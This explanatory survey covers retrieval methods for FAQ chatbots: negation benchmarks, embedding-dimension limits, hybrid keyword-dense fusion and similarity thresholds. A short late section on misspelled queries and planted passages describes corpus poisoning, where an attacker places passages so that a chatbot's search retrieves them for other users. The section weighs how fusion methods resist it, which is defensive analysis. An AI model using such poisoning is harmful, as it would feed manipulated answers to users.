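*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) is the standard test of negation in retrieval. It contains 2,556 pairs of passages whose main difference is a negation or something similar. In one pair, the first passage says that steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", and the second says that steel replaced nickel there too. For each passage, crowd workers wrote a question that only that passage answers. A system gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions, so random guessing scores 25%. Three people who each tried ten pairs made no mistakes.

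Most retrievers scored well below 25%. To see how this can happen, let p₁ and p₂ be the embeddings of the two passages and q₁ and q₂ those of the matching questions. The system needs

q₁ · (p₁ − p₂) > 0 and q₂ · (p₁ − p₂) < 0.

If the two questions have nearly the same embedding, the system usually ranks the same passage first for both and gets no credit. Weller and colleagues found that the embeddings of the two passages were also nearly identical, and that no retriever with one vector per text scored above 12%.

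A *multi-vector* retriever keeps a separate vector for each word piece. It matches each piece of the query to the most similar piece of the passage, then adds up the similarity scores. ColBERT, the best-known design, scored up to 19.7%. In every example Weller and colleagues inspected, its best matches did not include the negation words, so those words did not directly add to the score.

*Cross-encoders* did better, and the best one in the original test reached 50.6%. A cross-encoder processes the query and the passage together and scores their relevance without first reducing each to a separate vector, so it can compare "did not replace" in one directly with "except in" in the other.

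Two years later, *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and added newer models. It also tested *listwise re-ranking*, in which language models put the passages in order.

| System | How it compares texts | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 25% |
| TF-IDF | Word weights | 2.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | One vector per text | 22.6% |
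| GritLM-7B | One vector per text | 39.0% |
| ColBERTv1 | One vector per word piece | 19.8% |
| BGE reranker v2-m3 | Cross-encoder | 43.5% |
| Jina reranker v2 | Cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Language model orders the passages | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Language model orders the passages | 77.3% |

The TF-IDF score is not a fair measure of keyword search, because workers writing the questions were not allowed to use any word that appeared in only one of the two passages, and keyword search needs such words to tell the passages apart. The other scores show clear progress, and language models newer than o3-mini may do better. GritLM's result suggests that one vector can hold more information about negation than most models put there, although it is not clear why GritLM did so much better than other models of its size.

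Training on negation helps, but it can damage ordinary search. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained one single-vector model on NevIR's own examples and raised its score from 11.1% to 50.1%, but its *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) on the Bing queries in MS MARCO fell to 0.06. MRR is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first relevant passage. The version of the model with the best average on both tests scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO. The version chosen only for negation no longer gave enough weight to exact matches, and for one query it ranked passages about other famous people first.

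The skill also didn't transfer well to another form of negation. ExcluIR tests models on queries that exclude something, such as which flowers "besides tulips" grow in the Netherlands. Of the four types of model that van den Elsen and colleagues trained, only the cross-encoder improved on ExcluIR after training on NevIR, or on NevIR after training on ExcluIR. Training on both sets gave the best or nearly the best results for every type.

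*E-SENS* (2026), another approach to exclusion, splits the query into what the user wants and what they want to exclude, then penalises passages that match the excluded part. A customer who asks for "insurance that isn't life insurance" would then no longer see life insurance ranked at the top just because they mentioned it. The method needs extra computation for each query, and it fails if the program splits the query in the wrong place.

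Recent embedding models still give contradictory passages almost the same score. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reverse one claim in each passage, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited passages. For a query on the passage's topic, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 56.0% of the pairs it retrieved, and a recent Jina model did so in 52.2%. The median difference in score was 0.01 for both. BM25, a keyword formula related to TF-IDF, scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, and in 83.9% when the edit changed less than 2% of the text.

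These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the queries did not ask for the original claim over its opposite. A retriever that returned either passage was not necessarily wrong. BM25's rankings may also have little to do with meaning. For example, the formula gives longer texts lower scores, so adding a word like "not" can lower the score even if BM25 does not represent negation. Some of the edits were also faulty. One of the two human reviewers judged that only 58% of the edited passages they checked no longer supported the original claim. The tiny differences in the embedding scores are still a concern for a company whose knowledge base contains both an old rule and its replacement. If one passage says that customers can cancel and the other says that they can't, an embedding search may score them almost the same.

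### What a cross-encoder costs

A dense retriever can embed the whole knowledge base in advance. When a message arrives, it runs the neural model once and quickly compares the resulting vector with the stored ones. A cross-encoder can't compute its scores in advance because each score depends on both the message and the passage. With 10,000 stored passages, it would have to process 10,000 pairs for every message.

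Developers therefore usually let a faster method choose a shortlist and use the cross-encoder only to re-sort it. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the NevIR passages in *Preference Is Not Position*. They searched a collection of 2,081 passages using both embeddings and keywords, rather than giving the models just the two passages in a pair. They then re-sorted the top 20 results with either the BGE cross-encoder or Qwen3-14B, a language model that graded each passage from 0 to 4.

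| Method | Right passage ahead of its near-twin | Both questions in a pair correct | MRR of the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed search alone | 52.3% | 10.8% | 0.58 |
| With BGE cross-encoder | 69.8% | 43.4% | 0.74 |
| With Qwen3-14B | 77.5% | 59.0% | 0.75 |

Both models improved the order substantially, but they also made new mistakes. The cross-encoder corrected the order for 788 questions but got 310 wrong that the first search had got right. Qwen3-14B corrected 753 and got only 65 newly wrong. However, it gave the two contradictory passages the same grade in 27% of cases, usually the highest grade, and the original search order then broke the tie. These cases accounted for 61% of the remaining errors.

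A search that puts the right passage ahead of its near-twin still fails if both rank far down the list. Bian and colleagues also trained a small ranking model only on which passage in each pair should come first. It ordered slightly more pairs correctly than the mixed search, 56.6% compared with 52.3%, but the right passage's average rank dropped from 4 to 92. A chatbot that passes the top five passages to its generator would usually miss the answer.

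The compute required depends heavily on the model. The Jina cross-encoder has 278 million parameters, yet it scored more than twice as high on NevIR as RankLlama, a cross-encoder with 7 billion. Qwen3-14B needed much more compute because it wrote out its reasoning before grading each passage. Bian and colleagues allowed it up to 6,144 tokens (word pieces) per passage, so grading 20 passages for one question could take up to about 123,000 tokens.

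For a small knowledge base, a compact cross-encoder probably takes little enough compute to be practical. A bot with 50 stored questions could even compare the message with all of them and skip the first search. But NevIR tests only whether a model can choose the better of two passages. The toy bot has just one stored question, so it has no better match to choose for "I do not need a loan". A cross-encoder would help only if it scored that question low enough for the bot to reject it, and the NevIR experiments don't measure this.

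### Numbers, dates and roles

Numbers cause similar problems because language models process them as ordinary pieces of text. *NumColBERT* (2026) notes that models trained this way often fail to represent how large a number is or how close it is to another. A bag-of-words representation doesn't encode size either, so 1,000 is as far from 1,001 as from 10,000.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on a retrieval task that required attention to numbers. Their average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Accuracy was highest for decimals such as 0.5, at 0.62, and no better than chance for four-digit whole numbers. The models also treated 8% and 0.08 differently, even though the values are the same. The result is worrying for a company whose stored answers differ mainly in prices, ages or loan amounts.

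An older solution is to extract each quantity and its unit from the text and store them in a database. The program can then compare numbers directly, for example to find every loan over 5,000 euros. *NumColBERT* points out that such systems are rigid, because they depend on correct extraction and suit structured questions better than free-form ones. That rigidity may be acceptable in a narrow domain where the company already keeps its prices and limits in tables.

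Dates have the problems of both numbers and opposites. "Can I cancel before 1 March" and "Can I cancel after 1 March" differ by one word, and "before" and "after" appear in similar contexts. Changing the date alters only a digit or the name of a month. A system that extracts the date and applies the cancellation rule in code doesn't rely on the embedding to make this distinction.

Word order can also carry the meaning. "Does the insurer pay the garage?" and "Does the garage pay the insurer?" contain the same words, so any bag-of-words representation gives them a cosine similarity of 1. So does an average of fixed word embeddings, because addition gives the same result in any order.

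Neural retrievers do take word order into account, but perhaps not enough to track who did what to whom. Li and colleagues found that swapping two words in a query often had little effect on rankings. This helps when a customer types words in an odd order, but a retriever insensitive to order may also miss a reversal of roles. Most random swaps don't reverse roles, though, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence of this.

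### How many result sets can a fixed number of dimensions return?

Better training could teach a model to represent negation, numbers and roles more accurately, but a vector of fixed length also has a geometric limit. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many different sets of top results such vectors can produce.

Suppose a collection contains n documents and each query should return k of them. There are C(n, k) ways to choose a set of k documents. For every set, the researchers require a query vector that gives each wanted document a score at least 2γ higher than any unwanted one. This gap protects the ranking against small errors. All vectors have length 1 and d dimensions, so each is a list of d numbers.

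The proof starts with two different sets, S and T. Let a be a document that is only in S, and b one that is only in T. The query for S must score a at least 2γ above b, and the query for T must score b at least 2γ above a. Adding these conditions gives

(q_S − q_T) · (a − b) ≥ 4γ.

Since a and b have length 1, their difference has length 2 at most. The two queries must therefore be at least 2γ apart. Now draw a ball of radius γ around every query. None of the balls overlap, and all of them fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d, so

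C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

Embeddings need at least 23 dimensions to return every possible set of 10 documents from 1,000 with a gap of 0.2 in cosine similarity (γ = 0.1) between the documents in the set and the rest. The minimum rises to 425 for sets of 100 from a million documents, and to 4,257 for sets of 1,000 from ten million. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions. Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.02 would roughly halve these minimums.

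The formula gives a minimum, so the number of dimensions actually needed may be much higher. Weller and colleagues estimated it by adjusting the document and query vectors directly, without any text, trying to make every pair of documents rank first for its own query. This worked for up to about 47 documents with 12 dimensions and about 626 with 45. A curve fitted to these results suggests a limit of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. These are rough estimates, because the experiments stopped at 45 dimensions.

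The limit depends on numerical precision as well as the number of dimensions. Mathematicians had shown by 1985 that if any gap is enough, however small, about 2k dimensions can produce every set of k documents from a collection of any size. The construction requires numbers of unlimited precision, so real systems can't use it. The first version of the paper used a bound without a gap. The revised version makes the gap central to the argument and moves the older bound to an appendix.

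### The LIMIT test and its critics' best arguments

To test real models, Weller and colleagues created a dataset called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes. The 1,000 queries all have the form "Who likes apples?", and each has exactly two correct documents. The correct documents all come from the same set of 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. A smaller version of the dataset contains only these 46 documents.

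The table shows *recall*, the percentage of correct documents that appear among the first 2, 20 or 100 results. In the small version, random guessing would find about 4% in the first 2 and 43% in the first 20.

| System | 46 documents, first 2 | 46 documents, first 20 | 50,000 documents, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 19.0 | 73.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | 33.7 | 87.9 | 10.0 |
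| GritLM-7B | 38.4 | 90.5 | 12.9 |
| Promptriever (8B) | 54.3 | 97.7 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 83.5 | 99.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 97.8 | 100.0 | 93.6 |

The six single-vector models did surprisingly badly on such simple questions. Qwen3 Embedding scored highest of the six on BEIR, a popular collection of retrieval tests, but almost lowest on LIMIT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that received all 46 documents and 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.

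The dimension limit may not have caused these failures. The direct optimisation needed only 12 dimensions for the 46 documents, while the embedding models in the table had 3,072 or 4,096. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the small test points to other weaknesses in the models. Training one model on similar examples brought little improvement, with recall in the first 10 results reaching only 2.8%. They take this as evidence that unfamiliarity with the format was not the main problem.

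Pooling is another possible explanation. If a document's vector is the average of the vectors for 50 unrelated likes, its cosine similarity with any one of them is 1/√50, or about 0.14. Even small errors in the embeddings could then make the right document hard to find among 50,000 others. This would make LIMIT partly a test of documents that contain too many unrelated facts.

The test also favours keyword search, because the query and the right documents use the same word for each thing a person likes. When Weller and colleagues replaced these words with synonyms in the small version, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3 Embedding's by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector models.

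Another objection is that ordinary users rarely need every possible combination of documents. On a measure of how much queries overlap in their relevant documents, LIMIT scores 28.5, while the four standard datasets in the comparison score less than 0.6. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that may make occasional mistakes, and it can't be used to predict which combinations will fail. Weller and colleagues reply that search tests contain only a tiny sample of the queries people could ask, and that complex requests, such as those that join conditions with "and" or "or", create more combinations.

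For a small knowledge base, the dimension limit itself is unlikely to matter. With 1,000 stored items and a gap of 0.2, the formula requires at least 3 dimensions to return one answer and at least 13 to return any set of five passages. Even if the true requirement is several times higher, typical embeddings have far more dimensions than that.

The LIMIT results are still relevant because real models failed with only 46 documents. A stored question usually asks about one thing, but a long product page may list dozens of unrelated features, much as a document in LIMIT lists a person's unrelated likes. Splitting such pages into short passages should help with questions about a single feature, although the LIMIT experiments did not test this.

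### Embeddings crowded into a narrow cone

Many language models produce embeddings that point in roughly similar directions, within a narrow cone. Researchers call this *anisotropy*. As a result, even unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that every embedding combines a part that is the same for all texts with a part that depends on the individual text. If the shared part contributes a to the cosine similarity and the individual parts of two texts have a similarity of s, then

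cos = a + (1 − a) × s.

With a = 0.6, two unrelated texts score 0.6 instead of 0, and two texts whose individual parts have a similarity of 0.5 score 0.8. The order of the results stays the same, but the differences between scores shrink to 40% of what they were. A small disturbance, such as a spelling mistake, may then change which passage comes first.

Li and colleagues compared several properties of retrievers with their robustness. The average cosine similarity between pairs of document embeddings was the clearest sign of fragility. Models with a higher average tended to lose more performance after small changes to the wording or spelling of queries. A measure of how evenly the embeddings vary across dimensions had only a weak and inconsistent relationship with robustness. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to be more robust.

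Li and colleagues trained a model with an added penalty for crowding to spread the embeddings out, but this gave no consistent gain in robustness. Crowding may be a side effect of whatever makes a model fragile, such as its training data, rather than the cause. They therefore recommend using the average similarity as a diagnostic, not as a training target.

A developer can calculate this average with little compute by embedding a sample of passages and comparing every pair. It is most useful for comparing models on the same passages, because texts from a narrow domain are similar anyway. A knowledge base of loan questions only will have a high average even if the model places unrelated texts far apart.

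## Combining keyword matching with embeddings

Keyword matching and embeddings tend to fail on different messages. A keyword search finds an exact product code but misses "lend me money" when the stored question says "loan". An embedding search often matches the rephrased question but misses the code. Developers therefore combine the two, hoping that each will make up for the other's mistakes. How well this works depends on how often both make the same mistake, and on whether the merged results keep the right answer when only one method found it.

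### Joined vectors and the "not need" error

The telemarketing bot combines word counts and embeddings before it compares anything. The simplest way to do this is to join the two vectors, as Dong and Huang did with general and domain embeddings. If each has length 1 and the word counts get a share λ of the total weight, the similarity becomes

cos = λ × cos(words) + (1 − λ) × cos(embeddings).

The joined score always lies between the two separate scores, so it can rule out a false match only if at least one of them is below the threshold. "Can I increase my credit limit" and "Can I reduce my credit limit" scored 0.83 on words and 0.95 on averaged embeddings, so no choice of λ can bring their joined score below the threshold of 0.8.

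Zhang and colleagues attribute the fix for the "not need" error to the TF-IDF weighting rather than the joining. The toy bot shows why this fix may not work for other knowledge bases. Suppose TF-IDF gives "loan" a weight of 3, "need" 1, "not" 0.5, "do" 0.3, "I" 0.2 and "a" 0.1. In the table, "today" has a weight of 1, and "library", "kidney" and "laon" each have a weight of 3 because they are rare.

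| Message compared with "I need a loan" | Without weights | With TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| I do not need a loan | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| I need a loan today | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| I need a library loan | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| I need a kidney | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| I need a laon | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The weighting brings the library loan below the threshold, but it makes the "not need" error worse because "loan" dominates both vectors and "not" is too common to change the score much. To bring the score below 0.8, "not" would need a weight of about 2.4, so it would have to be nearly as rare in the knowledge base as "loan". That could happen if almost all the stored questions are worded positively, but it is unlikely in a knowledge base full of questions like "Why can I not log in?"

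### A banking chatbot that extended its keywords

*A Hybrid Approach to Question-answering for a Banking Chatbot on Turkish* (Dündar, Çekiç and colleagues, 2018) describes a Turkish bank's chatbot that used embeddings to improve keyword matching rather than as a separate component. The team took messages that customers had sent to the bank on Facebook Messenger, averaged the word embeddings in each, grouped the messages into 100 clusters and chose 30 as the bot's topics. Words near the centre of a cluster became keywords. The team then added words with similar embeddings, partly to cover the many forms a Turkish word can take through its suffixes.

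To compare two questions, the bot pairs each word in one with the words in the other and calculates

cosine similarity of the embeddings × similarity of the spelling,

where the second factor measures how many short letter sequences the words share. It keeps the best product for each word, adds up these products, and multiplies the total by the spelling similarity of the two whole questions.

Because the factors are multiplied, a pair of words scores high only if both factors are high. By letter pairs alone, "loaf" is closer to "loan" (0.6) than "laon" is (0.4). If the embedding of "laon" has a similarity of 0.9 to that of "loan", and the embedding of "loaf" only 0.1, the products are 0.36 for "laon" and 0.06 for "loaf". A similarity of 0.9 is realistic for a common typo. In the bank's data, the nearest neighbour of "kredi" (credit) was the misspelling "kreid". But synonyms that share no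 letter sequences get a product of 0, however close their embeddings are.

The test consisted of 138 rewordings of stored questions. The best version answered 90.57% correctly, compared with 72.46% for spelling similarity alone and 69.56% for the same method without keywords. A second test also counted a refusal as correct. If both tests used the same settings, the difference between a version's two results is the share of questions it refused.

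| Method | Right answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling alone | 100 | 13 | 25 |
| Embeddings alone (Word Mover's Distance) | 61 | 60 | 17 |
| Both, without keywords | 96 | 0 | 42 |
| Both, keywords only in either question | 119 | 9 | 10 |
| Both, keywords only in the stored question | 125 | 3 | 10 |

The keywords made the largest difference. Combining spelling and embeddings without them gave more wrong answers than either method alone, and adding them cut wrong answers from 42 to 10. This is decent evidence that a hybrid can handle rewording in a narrow domain, though the test was small.

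The test isn't evidence of wider robustness, because every question in it had a stored answer. It can't measure how often the bot would answer a question that has no stored answer. Turkish often marks negation inside the verb. "İstiyorum" means "I want" and "istemiyorum" means "I do not want". A method designed to treat different forms of a word as similar could easily confuse the two, and Dündar and colleagues report no test of such pairs.

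### Merging two searches

Many current systems keep the searches separate and merge their results. The keyword side is usually *BM25*, a formula that develops the ideas behind TF-IDF. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, write the score of a passage d for a query q as

BM25 scores how well a document d matches the keywords in a query q: BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L)). The sum runs over the terms t in the query. IDF(t) is larger for terms that appear in fewer documents, f is the number of times t appears in d, |d| is the length of d, and L is the average document length. The constant k₁ controls how much repeated terms add to the score, and b controls how much the score is adjusted for document length.

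The sum runs over the words t in the query. IDF(t) is higher for rarer words, f is the number of times t occurs in the passage, |d| is the length of the passage, and L is the average passage length. b controls how much the score drops for long passages, and k₁ limits the benefit of repeating a word. With k₁ = 0.9 and a passage of average length, one occurrence contributes 1 × IDF, two contribute 1.31 × IDF, and ten contribute 1.74 × IDF.

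BM25 scores can be well above 1, while cosine similarity is at most 1, so adding the raw scores would let the keyword search dominate. Developers can first rescale both lists, for example so that the best result in each gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and then take a weighted sum. The biomedical question-answering system described in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) gives BM25 a weight of 0.6 and the dense search 0.4, because these weights worked well on validation data.

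*Reciprocal rank fusion* (RRF) avoids the scaling problem by ignoring the scores. Each passage gets

score = Σ 1/(k + rank),

with one term for every list in which it appears. The usual value of k is 60, but developers can tune it. *DAPFAM* (2025), a study of patent search, tried four values and chose 30 for passages and 60 for whole documents. According to Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, RRF is the recommended or only merging method in several popular search products, including Elasticsearch and Azure AI Search.

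RRF favours passages that both searches return, even if neither ranks them highly. For example, a customer asks about error E104. The keyword search ranks the one passage that contains this code first, but the dense search doesn't find it. A general troubleshooting page comes tenth in both lists. With k = 60, the right passage scores 1/61, or 0.016, and the general page scores 2/70, or 0.029. A passage at rank r in both lists beats one that is first in a single list whenever r is less than k + 2, so the general page would win even if it came 61st in both.

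The length of the lists matters too. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a search for software tools that takes 15 candidates from each of its keyword and dense searches and returns five. The keyword search is meant to catch exact names like "create_pull_request", while the dense search handles requests like "open a new GitHub PR". If k is 60, every tool in both lists of 15 ranks above every tool in only one. Looking up codes and exact names directly before merging the lists is safer.

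RRF also discards the similarity scores that a threshold needs. The toy bot has only one stored question, so that question ranks first in both lists for any message that both searches can process. "I need a loan" and "I need a kidney" both give it the maximum score of 2/61. A bot that uses RRF has to decide whether to refuse based on something other than the RRF score.

### Results on specialist collections

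Chauhan and Agarwal tested merging results from BM25 and BGE-small, a small dense retriever, on seven collections. The weighted sum in the table gives 70% of the weight to the dense search. Scores are nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last column shows the share of queries for which neither search put a relevant passage in its first ten results.

| Collection | BM25 | Dense | RRF | Weighted sum | Neither search succeeds |
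|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 66.5 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 9.0% |
| FiQA (finance) | 23.6 | 38.5 | 36.7 | 40.9 | 29.6% |
| NFCorpus (medicine and nutrition) | 32.5 | 33.7 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 23.5% |
| ArguAna (counterarguments) | 41.4 | 59.5 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 9.6% |
| SciDocs (scientific citations) | 15.8 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 33.5% |
| TREC-COVID (COVID-19 research) | 65.6 | 66.6 | 80.1 | 71.7 | 0% |
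| Quora (duplicate questions) | 78.9 | 88.8 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 0.9% |

The weighted sum beat the dense search on every collection, usually by one or two points. RRF did worse than the dense search on five of the seven, because it gives a weak keyword search the same influence as a strong dense one. RRF helped where the keyword and dense searches were about equally good, most on TREC-COVID, although that collection has only 50 queries. Quora is the closest to a chatbot with stored questions, since the task is to find an existing question with the same meaning. RRF scored almost two points below the dense search there, and the weighted sum scored just over one point above it.

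These averages hide losses on many individual queries. The weighted sum ranked relevant passages worse than the dense search alone for 8% to 21% of queries, and RRF did so for 15% to 33%. The exact-code problem also appears here. On six collections, some queries had a relevant passage in the first ten results only with BM25. These were at most 7% of all queries, but the weighted sum ranked relevant passages worse than BM25 did for 87% to 95% of them. A company whose customers often quote error codes may have far more queries of this kind.

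Ideally, a program would merge the results only when this helps. Chauhan and Agarwal trained a classifier to predict harmful merges from 17 features of the query and its search scores. Given a harmed query and an unharmed one, it rated the harmed query as riskier 63% of the time on average within a collection and 59% on a collection it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar program that chose between merging and dense search alone never beat the fixed weighted sum on an unseen collection.

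Merging BM25 with a dense retriever can lower scores when the dense retriever is strong. Abdallah and colleagues tested this on BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions that require reasoning, where BM25 alone scored 14.5. Adding BM25 with equal weight raised a larger BGE model from 13.7 to 17.2, but lowered GTE-Qwen2 from 23.3 to 21.3 and ReasonIR from 24.1 to 21.2. They recommend merging only for retrievers that score below about 20 on BRIGHT. The equal weights probably explain part of the losses, since Chauhan and Agarwal got better results on most of their collections by giving the dense search a weight of 0.6 or 0.7.

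In *Domain-specific Question Answering with Hybrid Search*, Sultania, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested Adobe's assistant for questions about its products, the commercial case most like a company chatbot, on 187 questions. BM25 keyword matching scored 64.0 and a general OpenAI embedding model 76.0. A retriever trained on Adobe's own search clicks scored 82.8, a gain of 6.8 points over the general model, and adding BM25 to it gained another 1.7 points, for a score of 84.5. The team tuned the weight of BM25 on 60% of the questions and does not say whether the final scores include those questions, so the gain from keywords may be smaller.

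Sultania and colleagues also collected 30 irrelevant, sexual or manipulative queries that the assistant should decline. They describe the system as robust to misuse, but they credit this to a check that is independent of hybrid search and blocks answers too similar to the model's own instructions.

### Moving to an unfamiliar subject

Developers once had a stronger reason to keep BM25. Li and colleagues recount that early dense retrievers often performed worse than BM25 on collections unlike their training data. A dense retriever learns from its training data which texts belong together, and what it learns can fail to carry over to a new subject. BM25 only needs to count the words in the new collection.

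Current general-purpose retrievers have mostly reversed this. Li and colleagues estimate a score of 42.2 for Qwen3 and 12.4 for BM25 on what they call domain-specific knowledge bases, using a statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of each collection. But the category covers debate websites, programming problems and mathematical theorems, not customer service. About two thirds of its queries come from ArguAna, where a typical query is a 193-word argument and the task is to find a counterargument. A plain average over the category's seven collections gives 33.6 for Qwen3 and 19.5 for BM25, a clear lead but about half as large.

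BM25 also scored higher than Qwen3 on two of the seven datasets. The scores were 44.4 to 35.7 on Touché-2020, another set of arguments, and 7.9 to 1.0 on questions about the programming language Pony.

Retrievers tuned for reasoning generalize less well to new subjects than general-purpose models do. On BEIR, a broad mix of collections, the three that Li and colleagues tested averaged between 48 and 54, while the general-purpose models averaged between 62 and 65. ReasonEmbed was the best on BRIGHT by a wide margin, but it scored only 48.5 on Quora's duplicate questions, below BM25's 76.9. A developer who chose it for its reasoning scores would have a poor FAQ bot, which adding keyword search might improve a lot.

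### Misspelled queries and planted passages

A misspelling usually hurts a keyword search more than a modern dense one. If a user types "laon" instead of "loan", BM25 finds no passage that contains the misspelled word, so it ranks the passages by the other words in the message. RRF then gives this nearly useless list the same influence as the dense results. BM25 also can't match synonyms, and they lowered the scores of all the dense retrievers that Li and colleagues tested on Bing queries. Abdallah and colleagues found more variation on BRIGHT's longer questions, where synonyms reduced ReasonIR's score from 24.1 to 18.7 but slightly raised GTE-Qwen2's.

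Both teams tested the changed queries only on dense retrievers, so their results don't show whether a merged search would have been less affected. The same is true of Li and colleagues' tests of corpus poisoning, in which an attacker places passages in the knowledge base so that the search retrieves them for other people's queries.

The RRF formula suggests some protection against planted passages. A passage built only to have the right embedding may share no important words with the query and so be missing from the keyword list. It then scores at most 1/61 and ranks below everything near the top of both lists. A weighted sum protects less, because a passage that comes first in the dense search gets 70% of the maximum score without matching any keywords. Neither method would do much to stop an attacker who copies a likely question into the passage, since the passage should then rank high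 in both searches.

### Errors that both searches share

Merging the two result lists can't reliably find passages that both searches missed. In Chauhan and Agarwal's experiment, neither search had a relevant passage in its first ten results for up to 34% of queries. The weighted sum brought one into the first ten for at most 9% of these queries on any collection. This can happen only when a relevant passage ranks just below the first ten in at least one list and moves up as others fall.

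Some of these shared errors come from the wording, such as a "not" that neither search weighs heavily enough. Bian and colleagues ran the negation test on a search that already combined keywords with embeddings, and it still got most of the pairs wrong. Keyword and embedding searches can also both miss that roles have been reversed, such as who pays whom.

Other shared errors come from the knowledge base. If it has no answer about library loans, both searches may return the one about bank loans, and RRF then ranks it higher because both returned it. An outdated cancellation rule can also match the customer's words and general meaning as well as the current rule does.

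A developer can check how much merging could help by taking a sample of real messages and noting which search finds the right passage for each. If one search often succeeds where the other fails, merging is worth trying, and a keyword search adds little delay. In Chauhan and Agarwal's tests, BM25 took between 1 and 4 milliseconds per query. If both searches usually fail on the same messages, it is better to work on the missing answers or on a cross-encoder.

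## Similarity thresholds and out-of-scope questions

A search for the nearest stored question always finds one. If the toy bot has only "I need a loan" in its knowledge base and someone asks about the weather in Lisbon, the loan question is still the closest entry, because there is no other. A larger knowledge base has the same problem in a less obvious form, since some entry always comes first in the ranking, whether or not it answers the message. The bot therefore needs a rule for when the nearest question isn't near enough:

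return the answer to k* if sim(q, k*) ≥ τ, and otherwise decline.

Here q is the message, k* is the stored question most similar to it, and τ is the similarity threshold. When the chatbot declines, it can apologize, hand the conversation over to a person or generate a reply.

### False matches and missed matches

The rule can produce a false match or a *missed match*, in which the knowledge base holds the right answer but the score falls below the threshold. *Out-of-scope recall* is the share of out-of-scope messages that the bot declines.

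Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them out of scope. At one similarity threshold, its detector declines 60 of the 100, an out-of-scope recall of 60%, and leaves 40 false matches. It also declines 5% of the 900 in-scope questions, turning away 45 customers the bot could have answered. The table compares this threshold with two others, using invented but plausible rates and assuming that every in-scope question above the threshold gets the right answer.

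| Threshold | Out-of-scope messages declined | Proper questions declined | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 1% | 70 | 9 |
| Middle | 60% | 5% | 40 | 45 |
| High | 80% | 15% | 20 | 135 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the high one prevents 20 false matches but adds 90 missed ones. That is worthwhile only if a false match does at least 4.5 times as much harm as a missed one. A wrong answer about cancelling insurance may be that harmful, but one about opening hours probably isn't.

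The best threshold also depends on how many messages are out of scope. If there are 300 such messages instead of 100, the same change in threshold prevents 60 false matches and adds only 70 missed ones, so it is worthwhile if a false match is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as a missed one. In the next table, the threshold stays at the middle value and only the mix of messages changes.

| Out-of-scope messages per 1,000 | False matches | Missed matches | Share of answers that are wrong | Share of declined messages that were out of scope |
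|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 0.9% | 20% |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 4.5% | 57% |
| 300 | 120 | 35 | 15% | 84% |
| 680 | 272 | 16 | 47% | 96% |

The last row is plausible. About 68% of the test messages from Powerplay11, an online gaming chatbot, were out of scope, according to Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. Developers who choose a threshold using questions they wrote themselves may see hardly any out-of-scope messages until the bot goes live.

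Missed matches are also harder to count than false ones. A reviewer can find false matches by checking the answers in the log, but a declined message has no answer to check. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) points out that a reviewer may have to compare a declined message with every stored entry to find out whether one of them was right. For 1,000 declined messages and 500 stored questions, that could mean 500,000 comparisons. A company that reviews only the answers its bot gave will therefore tend to notice false matches and raise the threshold, without seeing the additional missed matches that result.

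### Why one threshold does not suit every message

A threshold of 0.8 makes sense only for the model the developers tuned it on. If a company switches to a model whose embeddings lie in a narrower cone and keeps the old threshold, its chatbot may start accepting messages that it used to reject.

Message length also matters, because a fixed threshold allows more replaced words in a longer question. When a customer replaces k words of an n-word stored question, an unweighted bag-of-words comparison gives a score of 1 − k/n, provided that no word occurs twice. In a five-word question, one replaced word lowers the score to 0.8. In a 20-word question, the customer can replace four words, perhaps including the product and the date, and still get the stored answer at a threshold of 0.8.

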